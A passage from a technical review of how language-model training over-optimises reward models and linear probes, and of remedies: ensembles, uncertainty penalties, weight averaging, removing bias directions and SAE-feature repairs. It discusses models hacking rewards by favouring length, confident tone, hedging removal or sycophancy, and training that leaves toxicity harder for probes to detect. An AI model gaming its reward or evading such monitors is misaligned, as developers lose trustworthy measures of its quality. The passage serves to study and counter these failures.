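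Robots that took the stated reward literally often drove into the lava, while those that treated it as evidence mostly avoided it. Both did worse in the classifier version, where the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target before the reward was computed. In the third version, which is the closest to a probe on activations, treating the reward as evidence worked about as well as when the robot had a feature for lava.

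These were small grids, and the method has to solve a planning problem for each candidate set of weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that a robot this cautious would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it would avoid lava. They suggest asking the designer in such cases, which for a language model would mean collecting labels for outputs whose scores are uncertain.

Choosing the reply with the highest lowest score also depends on which features count as zero. In the jargon example, the plain reply had features of (0, 0). If we measure features from the jargon-filled reply instead, the plain reply becomes (−4, 0) and the members score it −6, −2 and 2. The jargon-filled reply now scores 0 and beats the plain reply's lowest score of −6, although the weights are the same. The lowest score favours whichever option the developer uses as the reference point. In Lavaland,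 the average features from training worked best as the reference. Reward models trained on preferences have a related problem, because the data determine only the differences in score between replies to the same prompt. Each member can therefore add its own constant to the scores, and *RewardUQ* (2026) warns that these constants can inflate the apparent disagreement.

### A penalty without an ensemble

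Ensembles of full reward models take a lot of memory and computation, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes an estimate of uncertainty that needs less of both. With a linear reward, a developer can do without the ensemble. When ordinary regression determines the weights, their uncertainty is proportional to Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the features' covariance matrix in the training data. The penalty becomes κ√(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ), which is large in directions where the data barely vary. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a penalty of this kind for a reward model's final linear layer, using the features of outputs from before reinforcement learning, and adds a reference vector to measure from.

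This penalty can block some errors that all members of an ensemble share. Suppose confidence had a standard deviation of 0.5 in the training data. With κ = 1, each unit of confidence adds 1 point to the reward and 2 to the penalty, so the overconfident reply scores −4 and loses to the plain one. If the standard deviation were 2, each unit would add only half a point to the penalty, and the overconfident reply would still win with a score of 2. The penalty depends on how unusual an output is, regardless of whether people like it.

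### The language-model experiments of 2023 and 2024

The best-known tests of reward ensembles are a few years old and used small models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human raters. They optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter language model against ensembles of five proxy reward models, most of which had 44 million parameters. All five learned from the same preference data and differed only in their random seeds. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

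In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 samples, the ensembles ended with gold scores up to about 30% higher than the average single proxy, or 75% higher with the noisy labels. Using the lowest score or penalising the variance of the members' scores prevented over-optimisation in both cases, while using the plain average prevented it only with clean labels. In reinforcement learning, the lowest-score and variance-penalty rules reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) to stop it. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2, which eliminated much of the improvement.

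During reinforcement learning on the average score with noisy labels, the variance among the members' scores grew about 2.5-fold, but with the variance penalty it grew by only 20%. Optimising the average had evidently led the model towards outputs that some members overrated, which is the failure that caution can prevent. However, the gold model supplied both the labels and the final grades, so any bias it had would have counted as quality.

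Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and got less encouraging results. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times. The resulting 25 reward models per task and size had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 outputs, their top-scoring outputs differed more than half the time.

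They compared ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs with ensembles of reward models that shared one run. The results below are for choosing summaries of Reddit posts with the largest reward models (3 billion parameters). A bigger reward model judged how often the chosen summary beat one from the original model.

| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
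| Average of five, same pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Average of five, different pretraining runs | 90.0% |

Separate pretraining gives the ensemble members different features as well as different weights. With probes, the nearest equivalent would be to run the same text through several different models and fit a probe to each. Refitting only the last layer makes the members less diverse. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites earlier work in which ensembles of linear heads were less effective against reward hacking than ensembles whose members were lightly fine-tuned separately.

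Even ensemble members that were pretrained separately shared weaknesses. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the answers contained lists, compared with 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The same changes appeared when Eisenstein and colleagues trained on the members one at a time, so there was no useful disagreement between members to penalise. They argue that this happens because training can move outputs so far from the labelled data that all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way.

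Eisenstein and colleagues also found little difference between the rules. Averaging was usually the best rule or close to it, and taking the lowest score did worse overall, whereas Coste and colleagues got their best results from the cautious rules. Model size may explain part of this disagreement, since Coste and colleagues' proxies were mostly tiny, and the cautious rules also had a slight advantage among Eisenstein and colleagues' smaller models. Small or noisily trained members probably make more mistakes that the other members don't share, and cautious rules can catch that kind of mistake.

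### Averaging the weights of whole models

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tune several copies of one pretrained model with slightly different settings, then average their weights, rather than their scores, to get a single reward model. Running it takes no more computation than running one of the copies. For linear probes on the same frozen features, this has no advantage over averaging the scores, because both give exactly the same reward.

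Averaging the reward models' weights can give a different result from averaging their scores when fine-tuning changes the features too. In a simplified two-layer model, a feature that a fraction p of the runs learn gets a weight proportional to p if the developer averages scores, and to p² if the developer averages weights. With averaged weights, a feature that 90% of runs learn therefore keeps 0.81 of its full weight, while one that 20% learn keeps 0.04. This largely removes the quirks of individual runs, such as memorised labelling errors, but a mistake that every run learns (p = 1) keeps its full weight.

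The experiments fit this account fairly well. On the Reddit summaries, a model trained with WARM beat one trained with a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. The judge was the language model that had labelled the training data, so shared biases could have gone unnoticed. A separate control reward still collapsed when training continued for long enough. Averaging more reward models delayed the collapse, but the control reward peaked no higher with ten models than with six.

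*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found the same limit when it trained a language model on the judgements of several evaluator models instead of on known answers. Several evaluators gave a smoother reward than one. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising.

### Ten probes against toxicity

The closest test for linear feature rewards is in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025). Wehner and Fritz examined whether training against several probes leaves toxicity easier to detect afterwards than training against one. The model, Gemma-3-1B without alignment training, had to reply to toxic online comments. Each probe was a logistic regression on the layer 20 activations, averaged over the reply. They fitted each probe to a different set of 500 replies, which a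 text classifier had labelled as toxic or not.

In one experiment, the untrained model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments. The model then trained on a pair of replies for each comment, with the lowest toxicity score marking the preferred reply and the highest marking the rejected one. The scores came from the text classifier, from one probe, or from the average of ten. In another experiment, the model learned to imitate toxic comments while a penalty pushed down the probe's toxicity estimate. Gradients passed through the probe into the model, and the penalty alternated among ten probes.

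Before training, 22% to 23% of replies were toxic. The last three columns give the probes' AUC after training. Wehner and Fritz did not use the held-out probes in training, and they fitted the retrained probes to the trained model's activations.

| Training | Toxic replies | Training probes | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs chosen by the text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
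| Pairs chosen by one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Pairs chosen by ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Imitation, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Imitation, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Imitation, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Ten probes reduced toxicity no more than one did. Ten vectors of equal length still have a lot in common when their average cosine similarity is only 0.25, as it was for these probes' weight vectors (1 would mean the same direction and 0 unrelated ones). Pushing the activations along the vectors' average direction raises or lowers every probe's score by about 57% as much as an equally long push along that probe's own direction. If all the similarities are equal, the scores change by the same amount, so the push creates no disagreement among the probes. The probes also learned from the same classifier's labels,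 so they probably inherited the same mistakes about what is toxic.

Wehner and Fritz conclude that diverse probes are largely unnecessary if a developer can retrain a probe afterwards. The imitation experiment supports this. After the model was trained against one probe, that probe's AUC was 0.942, and new probes reached 0.973. The preference experiment supports it less well, because new probes reached only 0.770 after the model was trained with the text classifier. They did worse than the old held-out probes, perhaps because the trained model produced fewer toxic replies to learn from. Training against ten probes also left toxicity easier to detect than training against one. But each condition was run only once, and the toxicity rates came from 100 prompts, so the gap between 11% and 15% is only four replies.

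They were surprised that choosing pairs with probes preserved detection better than choosing them with the classifier. They suggest that preference training encourages the model to keep the features that separate good replies from bad ones. It probably also matters that the untrained model wrote all the replies before training began. The probes only had to rank ordinary outputs, as in best-of-n selection, so training could not push the model to find new replies that the probes misjudged. The Countdown model's training could do this, and ten probes fitted to the same kind of solutions would probably have rewarded its methodical style just as one did.

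## Can the reward itself be repaired?

If all the probes make the same mistake, a developer who knows what it is can edit the reward, whereas fitting more probes wouldn't correct it. If a probe rewards a methodical tone, part of its weight vector points towards that tone, and the developer can subtract that part. The developer can easily calculate exactly how this changes the score, but it is much harder to predict how it changes the outputs.

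### Removing a direction

Let u be a vector of length 1 that points in the direction of the bias. The edited weights are

w′ = w − (w·u)u

Since w′·u = 0, moving an output's features along u no longer changes its score. In the Titanic example, the weights are w = (2, 1) and the bias is towards confidence, so u = (0, 1) and w′ = (2, 0). The right reply now scores 1.8 and the wrong one 0.8.

The developer has to estimate u from a model's activations, usually as a difference in means. The estimate can easily include something useful as well. If the confident examples were also more accurate, u might be estimated as (0.6, 0.8). Then w·u = 2 and w′ = (0.8, −0.6). The correct reply still scores highest, but the weight on accuracy has fallen by more than half, and the score now penalises confidence even in correct replies.

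Even with a perfect estimate, some of the bias can remain because the reward still favours features correlated with it. Suppose a reward gives length and bulleted lists a weight of 1 each, and the two features each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 among the base model's outputs. In the Gaussian model, steering at strength s moves the average features by sΣw, so length rises by 1.8s. If the developer deletes the weight on length, length still rises by 0.8s, because the reward still favours lists and replies with lists are usually longer.

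### Editing reward models after training

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested this repair on four recent reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and an older, weaker one based on DeBERTa. They estimated each bias direction from the final-layer activations at the last token, then subtracted the activations' component along that direction before the output layer computed the reward. When the output layer is linear, removing the direction from its weights instead gives the same score, since w·(h − (h·u)u) = (w − (w·u)u)·h, where w is the weight vector, h is the activation vector and u is the unit vector along the bias direction.

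To measure length bias, they collected three answers to each of many grade-school mathematics questions: a wrong one, a correct one of similar length (both averaged under 190 words), and a wordier version of the correct one, averaging 477 words. An unbiased reward model would rank each correct version above the wrong answer equally often. The DeBERTa model ranked the wordy version above the wrong answer much more often than it did the shorter one. Several newer models had the opposite bias, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for a preference for length when curating the training data. The edit narrowed the gap in both cases.

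The reward models also penalised hedging. When a correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Removing the hedging direction reduced this penalty, and a similar edit reduced some models' bias towards answers in certain positions in a list. All three edits together did little general damage, lowering average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%.

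Deciding how much of a direction to remove is harder. In another test, the reward models scored correct answers labelled with low, medium or high confidence. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation (higher is better) between the label that received the highest reward and whether the reward model could pick out the correct answer.

| Reward model | No edit | Half removed | All removed | 1.5 times removed |
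|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

In the two Llama models, the direction evidently carried useful information as well as bias, so removing all of it did harm.

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues chose questions on which a reward model already ranked the correct answer first, then added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The models favoured the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. No linear edit reduced this without making the models worse in another way, such as less agreement with users who were right. This is the same problem as in the u = (0.6, 0.8) example. A better estimate of u won't help if the model represents agreement and correctness along nearly the same direction.

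The edit also modestly improved how the reward models selected answers. When Fein and colleagues used the models to choose among 64 answers to each grade-school mathematics question, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. According to the per-model figures in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), the whole gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The four newer models averaged about 69.4% before and after. On open-ended prompts, four of the five edited models chose better replies than their unedited versions, according to a measure that corrects for length. The edited AllenAI model chose worse ones, winning only 46.2% of comparisons.

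### Removing several directions at once

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) edits the output layer to counter several kinds of reward hacking at once. Lawyers helped write good answers to questions about law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to introduce one fault, such as an invented authority or a missing caveat, while keeping the length and structure. Together with pairs from an existing benchmark, these made 1,203 pairs in 13 categories.

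For each of a reward model's three or four weakest categories, they took the training pairs in which the faulty answer scored higher and averaged the difference in activations. This gave one direction per category. The edit is

w′ = w − αPw

where P projects onto the space that these directions span. They chose α separately for each model, between 1.1 and 2.5, so they always subtracted more than the whole component.

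They compared the edit with fine-tuning the reward model on the same training pairs, mixed with five times as many general ones. The results below show how often the better answer scored higher, averaged over eight reward models.

| Test pairs | Original | Fine-tuned | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories chosen for editing | 62% | 70% | 86% |
| Other categories | 80% | 82% | 81% |
| RM-Bench, hard subset | 56% | 57% | 62% |

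The paper's text gives somewhat smaller gains for the edit than its results table does. On the chosen categories, the edit worked much better than fine-tuning, with only about 20 training pairs per category. Fine-tuning did slightly better on the other categories, where the edit lowered three models' scores. The RM-Bench gain is weaker evidence of general improvement, because Liu and colleagues considered RM-Bench results when they chose α.

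Liu and colleagues also split each direction into a part that tracked style and a remainder. Removing the whole direction raised accuracy on the chosen categories by 16.7 points, while removing only the remainder raised it by 5.3 and removing only the style part lowered it by 0.8. A developer who deletes a general style direction may therefore leave most of a fault that looks stylistic uncorrected. HARVE shows that an edit can correct known errors, but it didn't use the edited rewards for selection or training, so it doesn't show that the correction holds under optimisation.

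### Adjusting individual SAE features

SAE features let a developer make narrower edits. In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) worked with process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. In one example, a step that required x to be both at least 5 and at most −5 scored 0.973. They trained an SAE on each layer of the reward model, labelled some steps as normal and others as wrong but highly scored, and looked for features that differed between the two groups.

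The adjustment estimates a step's score with the suspect feature present and with it absent, then averages the two. Suppose a wrong step containing a stock phrase scores 0.9 and would score 0.3 without it, while a correct step without the phrase scores 0.7 and would score 0.95 with it. The wrong step scores higher at first, but after the adjustment it scores 0.60 and the correct step scores 0.83. In a linear reward, this averaging adds the same constant to every output, so it ranks outputs the same way as setting the feature's weight to zero. It can produce a different ranking only when the reward is nonlinear.

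Song and colleagues report that guiding a search for solutions with the adjusted scores raised accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, while adjusting random features had little effect. The method assumes that the suspect features are unrelated to correctness. Comparing the two groups can't establish this, because every step in one group is wrong, so a feature that differs between them may be a sign of the error.

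In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) go further and train a language model on the repaired reward. Their method starts from a model that has already learned to hack its reward, and doesn't need access to that reward. It trains a new reward network to pick out the hacked model's response from among responses by the model from before it learned to hack. The network's output layer is linear, so an SAE on the layer before it turns the reward into a weighted sum of features.

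To find the features responsible for hacking, Beigi and colleagues compare each feature's average contribution to the reward on known hacked examples with its usual contribution. They flag a feature if its contribution on the hacked examples is positive and more than two standard deviations above its usual level. For example, if a feature usually adds 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and adds 0.5 on hacked examples, they flag it because the increase is three standard deviations. A feature that usually adds 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and adds 1.2 on hacked examples stays in the reward because the increase is only half a standard deviation, even though it contributes more than the first feature.

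The developer can then drop the flagged features, penalise them, or cap their average contribution with a self-adjusting penalty, much like the limit on retractions in the hallucination experiment. Another option is to fine-tune on responses that earned high rewards without those features. Penalising SAE features has an advantage over reversing a direction in raw activations because SAE features can't go below zero. Once the model stops activating a flagged feature, it can't increase its reward further by avoiding it.

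Beigi and colleagues tested the method on an artificial proxy reward, excessive length and excessive refusal. The reconstructed reward correlated with the original at 0.89 or higher. Training on the repaired rewards reduced hacking while keeping other abilities within 3% of the original model's. But the method can find only features that stand out in already collected hacked examples, so it offers little protection against a new hack that appears during the repair.

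### Where the pressure goes

Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one bias often redirects optimisation towards others, which they call reward bias substitution. Their main experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning against Skywork-Llama-8B, with a penalty on length:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens)/100

They ran 600 steps with four random seeds for each value of λ, then tested the models on other questions.

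| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU, multiple choice | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA, written answers | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUC of confidence as a predictor of correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened replies as intended, and the multiple-choice results on MMLU showed no problem. But at λ = 8 the model got many more factual questions wrong while stating slightly more confidence in its answers. Training without the penalty caused neither change. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed these problems. Lamparth and colleagues attribute them to short replies leaving out hedges, which reward models tend to penalise anyway.

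The harm is clear, but the explanation is less certain. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, and 15 of those 19 extra points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. The penalty may therefore have mainly damaged the model's factual answers. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't directly test whether the model had come to rely more on confidence to earn reward. The penalty at λ = 8 also overcorrected the length bias, making replies shorter than they had been before training. At λ = 4, length was close to its original level, and the changes in accuracy and confidence were small enough to be due to chance.

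Other evidence supports the general worry that a reward still has faults to exploit after its preference for length is removed. Lamparth and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which three other models trained with the same kind of length penalty still got worse late in training, with excessive refusal as the remaining fault. They also cite an audit of Skywork-Llama-8B that found ten traits it rewarded but a strong language model disfavoured, including triple spaces and made-up quotations.

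The Gaussian model predicts when removing one feature from the reward would increase another. If a developer deletes a weight a on length, the average of any other feature changes by −s·a·c, where c is that feature's covariance with length among the base model's outputs. For example, if confident replies are usually shorter and c is −0.5, deleting a weight of 1 raises average confidence by 0.5s, whereas if c is positive, confidence falls.

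Lamparth and colleagues use the same formula to prove that no benchmark made of fixed outputs can show whether a repair will work. They construct four cases with the same reward, edit, goal and benchmark data, and vary only the base model. With features labelled here as length, confidence and quality, s = 1 and a = 1, the cases are:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
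|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The edit improves quality in two cases and reduces it in the other two, although every benchmark score is identical. Lamparth and colleagues classify the third case as harmful substitution, but the term doesn't fit well because the other biased feature decreases in that case. The proof therefore shows that benchmark scores aren't enough to confirm that a repair worked, but it doesn't show that optimisation pressure usually moves to another bias.

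Removing a feature from the reward can also shift pressure onto features uncorrelated with it if the developer steers to a fixed KL divergence. Suppose accuracy, length and confidence are uncorrelated, each with variance 1, and have reward weights of 1, 2 and 2. At 4.5 nats, their averages rise by 1, 2 and 2. If the developer removes length from the reward and steers to 4.5 nats again, accuracy rises by 1.34 and confidence by 2.68. The useful feature, accuracy, and the remaining bias, confidence, both rise about a third more than before.

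### Testing a repair under optimisation

Lamparth and colleagues propose testing the edited reward by optimising against it. The developer uses it for best-of-n selection or a short training run, then measures correctness and features that the edit didn't target, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They recommend doing this with at least two base models from different families, and reporting how much the edit changed the spread of the scores. If quality falls, the developer should try removing only part of the direction. If quality improves at some partial strength, that means the full edit went too far, while a failure to improve at any strength suggests that the feature carried useful information.

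Few researchers do all this. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repairs, and none came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. They also retested a repair that fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the reward. Across all replies to a set of open-ended prompts, the average correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among replies to the same prompt, which best-of-n compares, its magnitude rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. On mathematics problems, one reward model's best-of-64 accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9% after the repair.

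Developers can make a rough first check of the edited reward without any training if they have a large sample of the base model's outputs. They can weight each output by exp(r(x)/β), first with the old reward and then with the edited one, and compare the two weighted averages of each feature they can measure. This check becomes unreliable when the steered model would write outputs that are rare in the sample. Even a full test covers only the features they measure.

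### Refitting the reward and balancing its data

A developer can also refit the reward on labelled outputs from the steered model. This addresses features whose meaning changes, because the new labels come from the outputs where the old score failed. The developer needs a reliable source of labels but doesn't have to identify the bias first.

The marker counts from the Countdown experiments show how refitting could overshoot. About 68% of the verifier-trained model's responses with at least three methodical phrases were correct, compared with 59% of the rest. If we add an equal number of responses from the probe-trained model, which were all methodical and mostly wrong, only about 16% of the methodical responses in the combined set are correct. A probe fitted to this mixture could easily learn to penalise a methodical style, and training a model on that probe might then produce careless-looking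 answers that are no more accurate. Refitting would have to continue for several rounds, which could eventually produce a model that no probe can read, a risk Nanda raised.

Balancing the data is meant to stop style from predicting correctness. In the original Countdown responses, about 5% were methodical and wrong, 10% methodical and right, 34% plain and wrong, and 51% plain and right. Giving each group a quarter of the total weight would remove the link between style and correctness without generating new outputs. However, each methodical, wrong response would count about five times as much, so a few hundred examples would have a large influence on the probe.

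Matched pairs do something similar for rewards fitted to preferences. The Bradley–Terry rule depends only on the difference between two responses' features, so if both responses in every pair have the same length, the data give no reason to put weight on length. Liu and colleagues tested this approach in their fine-tuning comparison and got modest results from a small number of pairs. Lamparth and colleagues describe a more encouraging experiment, in which other researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reward model on contrasting instructions. Its accuracy on preference tests changed by at most one point, but people found the language model trained on it more useful (57.8% against 50.9%).

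Neither repair can supply information that the features lack, as multiplying the Countdown probe's score by the verifier's did.

Most of the evidence for these repairs comes from large reward models:

| Researchers | Repair | Reward | Optimisation in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues | Remove bias directions | Final layer of five reward models | Best-of-64 for length, none for other biases |
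| Liu and colleagues | Remove several directions, or fine-tune on matched pairs | Eight reward models | None |
| Song and colleagues | Average over suspect SAE features | Process reward models | Search over reasoning steps |
| Beigi and colleagues | Drop, penalise or cap SAE features | Weighted sum of SAE features | Further training |
| Lamparth and colleagues | Penalise length | One reward model | Reinforcement learning |

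The edits to a reward model's final layer can be applied mathematically to a probe, but they may remove more or less useful information there because the reward model's features have adapted to preference data and the probe's have not. Only Beigi and colleagues trained a language model on a repaired reward that was explicitly a weighted sum of features. Wehner and Fritz refitted small probes after training, but they used them to detect toxicity and did not train on the refitted probes. A direct test would be to balance or refit the Countdown probe, train on it again and score the result with the verifier.
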